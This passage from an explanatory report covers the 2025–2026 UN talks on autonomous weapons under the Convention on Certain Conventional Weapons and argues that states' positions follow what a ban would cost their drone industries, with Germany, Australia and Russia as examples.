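Governments have also taken positions on binding international rules, which would limit every seller and buyer at once. In September 2025, 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement at UN talks. Australia didn't join them. The Cove describes Australia's position as permissive and close to that of the United States and Britain, with which it has co-sponsored papers at the talks.

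In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, met in Geneva for a week. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement within a year. More than 100 states had been pushing for a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). But the convention makes decisions by consensus, so any one country can block them.

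After an all-night session, the delegates agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, which may not be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Accounts differ slightly on who was responsible for the collapse. Bot Mutiny, summarising *The Guardian*, attributes it to Russian objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) name both Russia and the United States.

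A handful of countries is too few to show whether having a large drone industry leads a government to oppose strict rules, because large industries and large military ambitions tend to go together. Russia opposes such rules, but its arms industry has little venture capital, so competition among start-ups is an unlikely reason. Russia is also fighting a war with these weapons. The United States has many competing start-ups, but it also has global military commitments and a rival in China.

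Germany and Australia weaken the pattern further. Germany is building up three competing drone makers and supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Australia has a much smaller arms industry and did not join the 42-state statement. Brazil, which also has a substantial arms industry, helped lead the push for a treaty.

Governments' positions may depend more on what they would have to give up. A ban on weapons beyond human control wouldn't stop Helsing, Stark or Rheinmetall from selling drones that wait for an operator's approval, so Germany can support it without giving up anything it has ordered. A stricter treaty that required a person to approve every strike would be harder for Germany to support, because it would also limit what future software updates could do. Germany wants its new drones ready in Lithuania in 2027, a year before the diplomats' deadline for drafting an accord.
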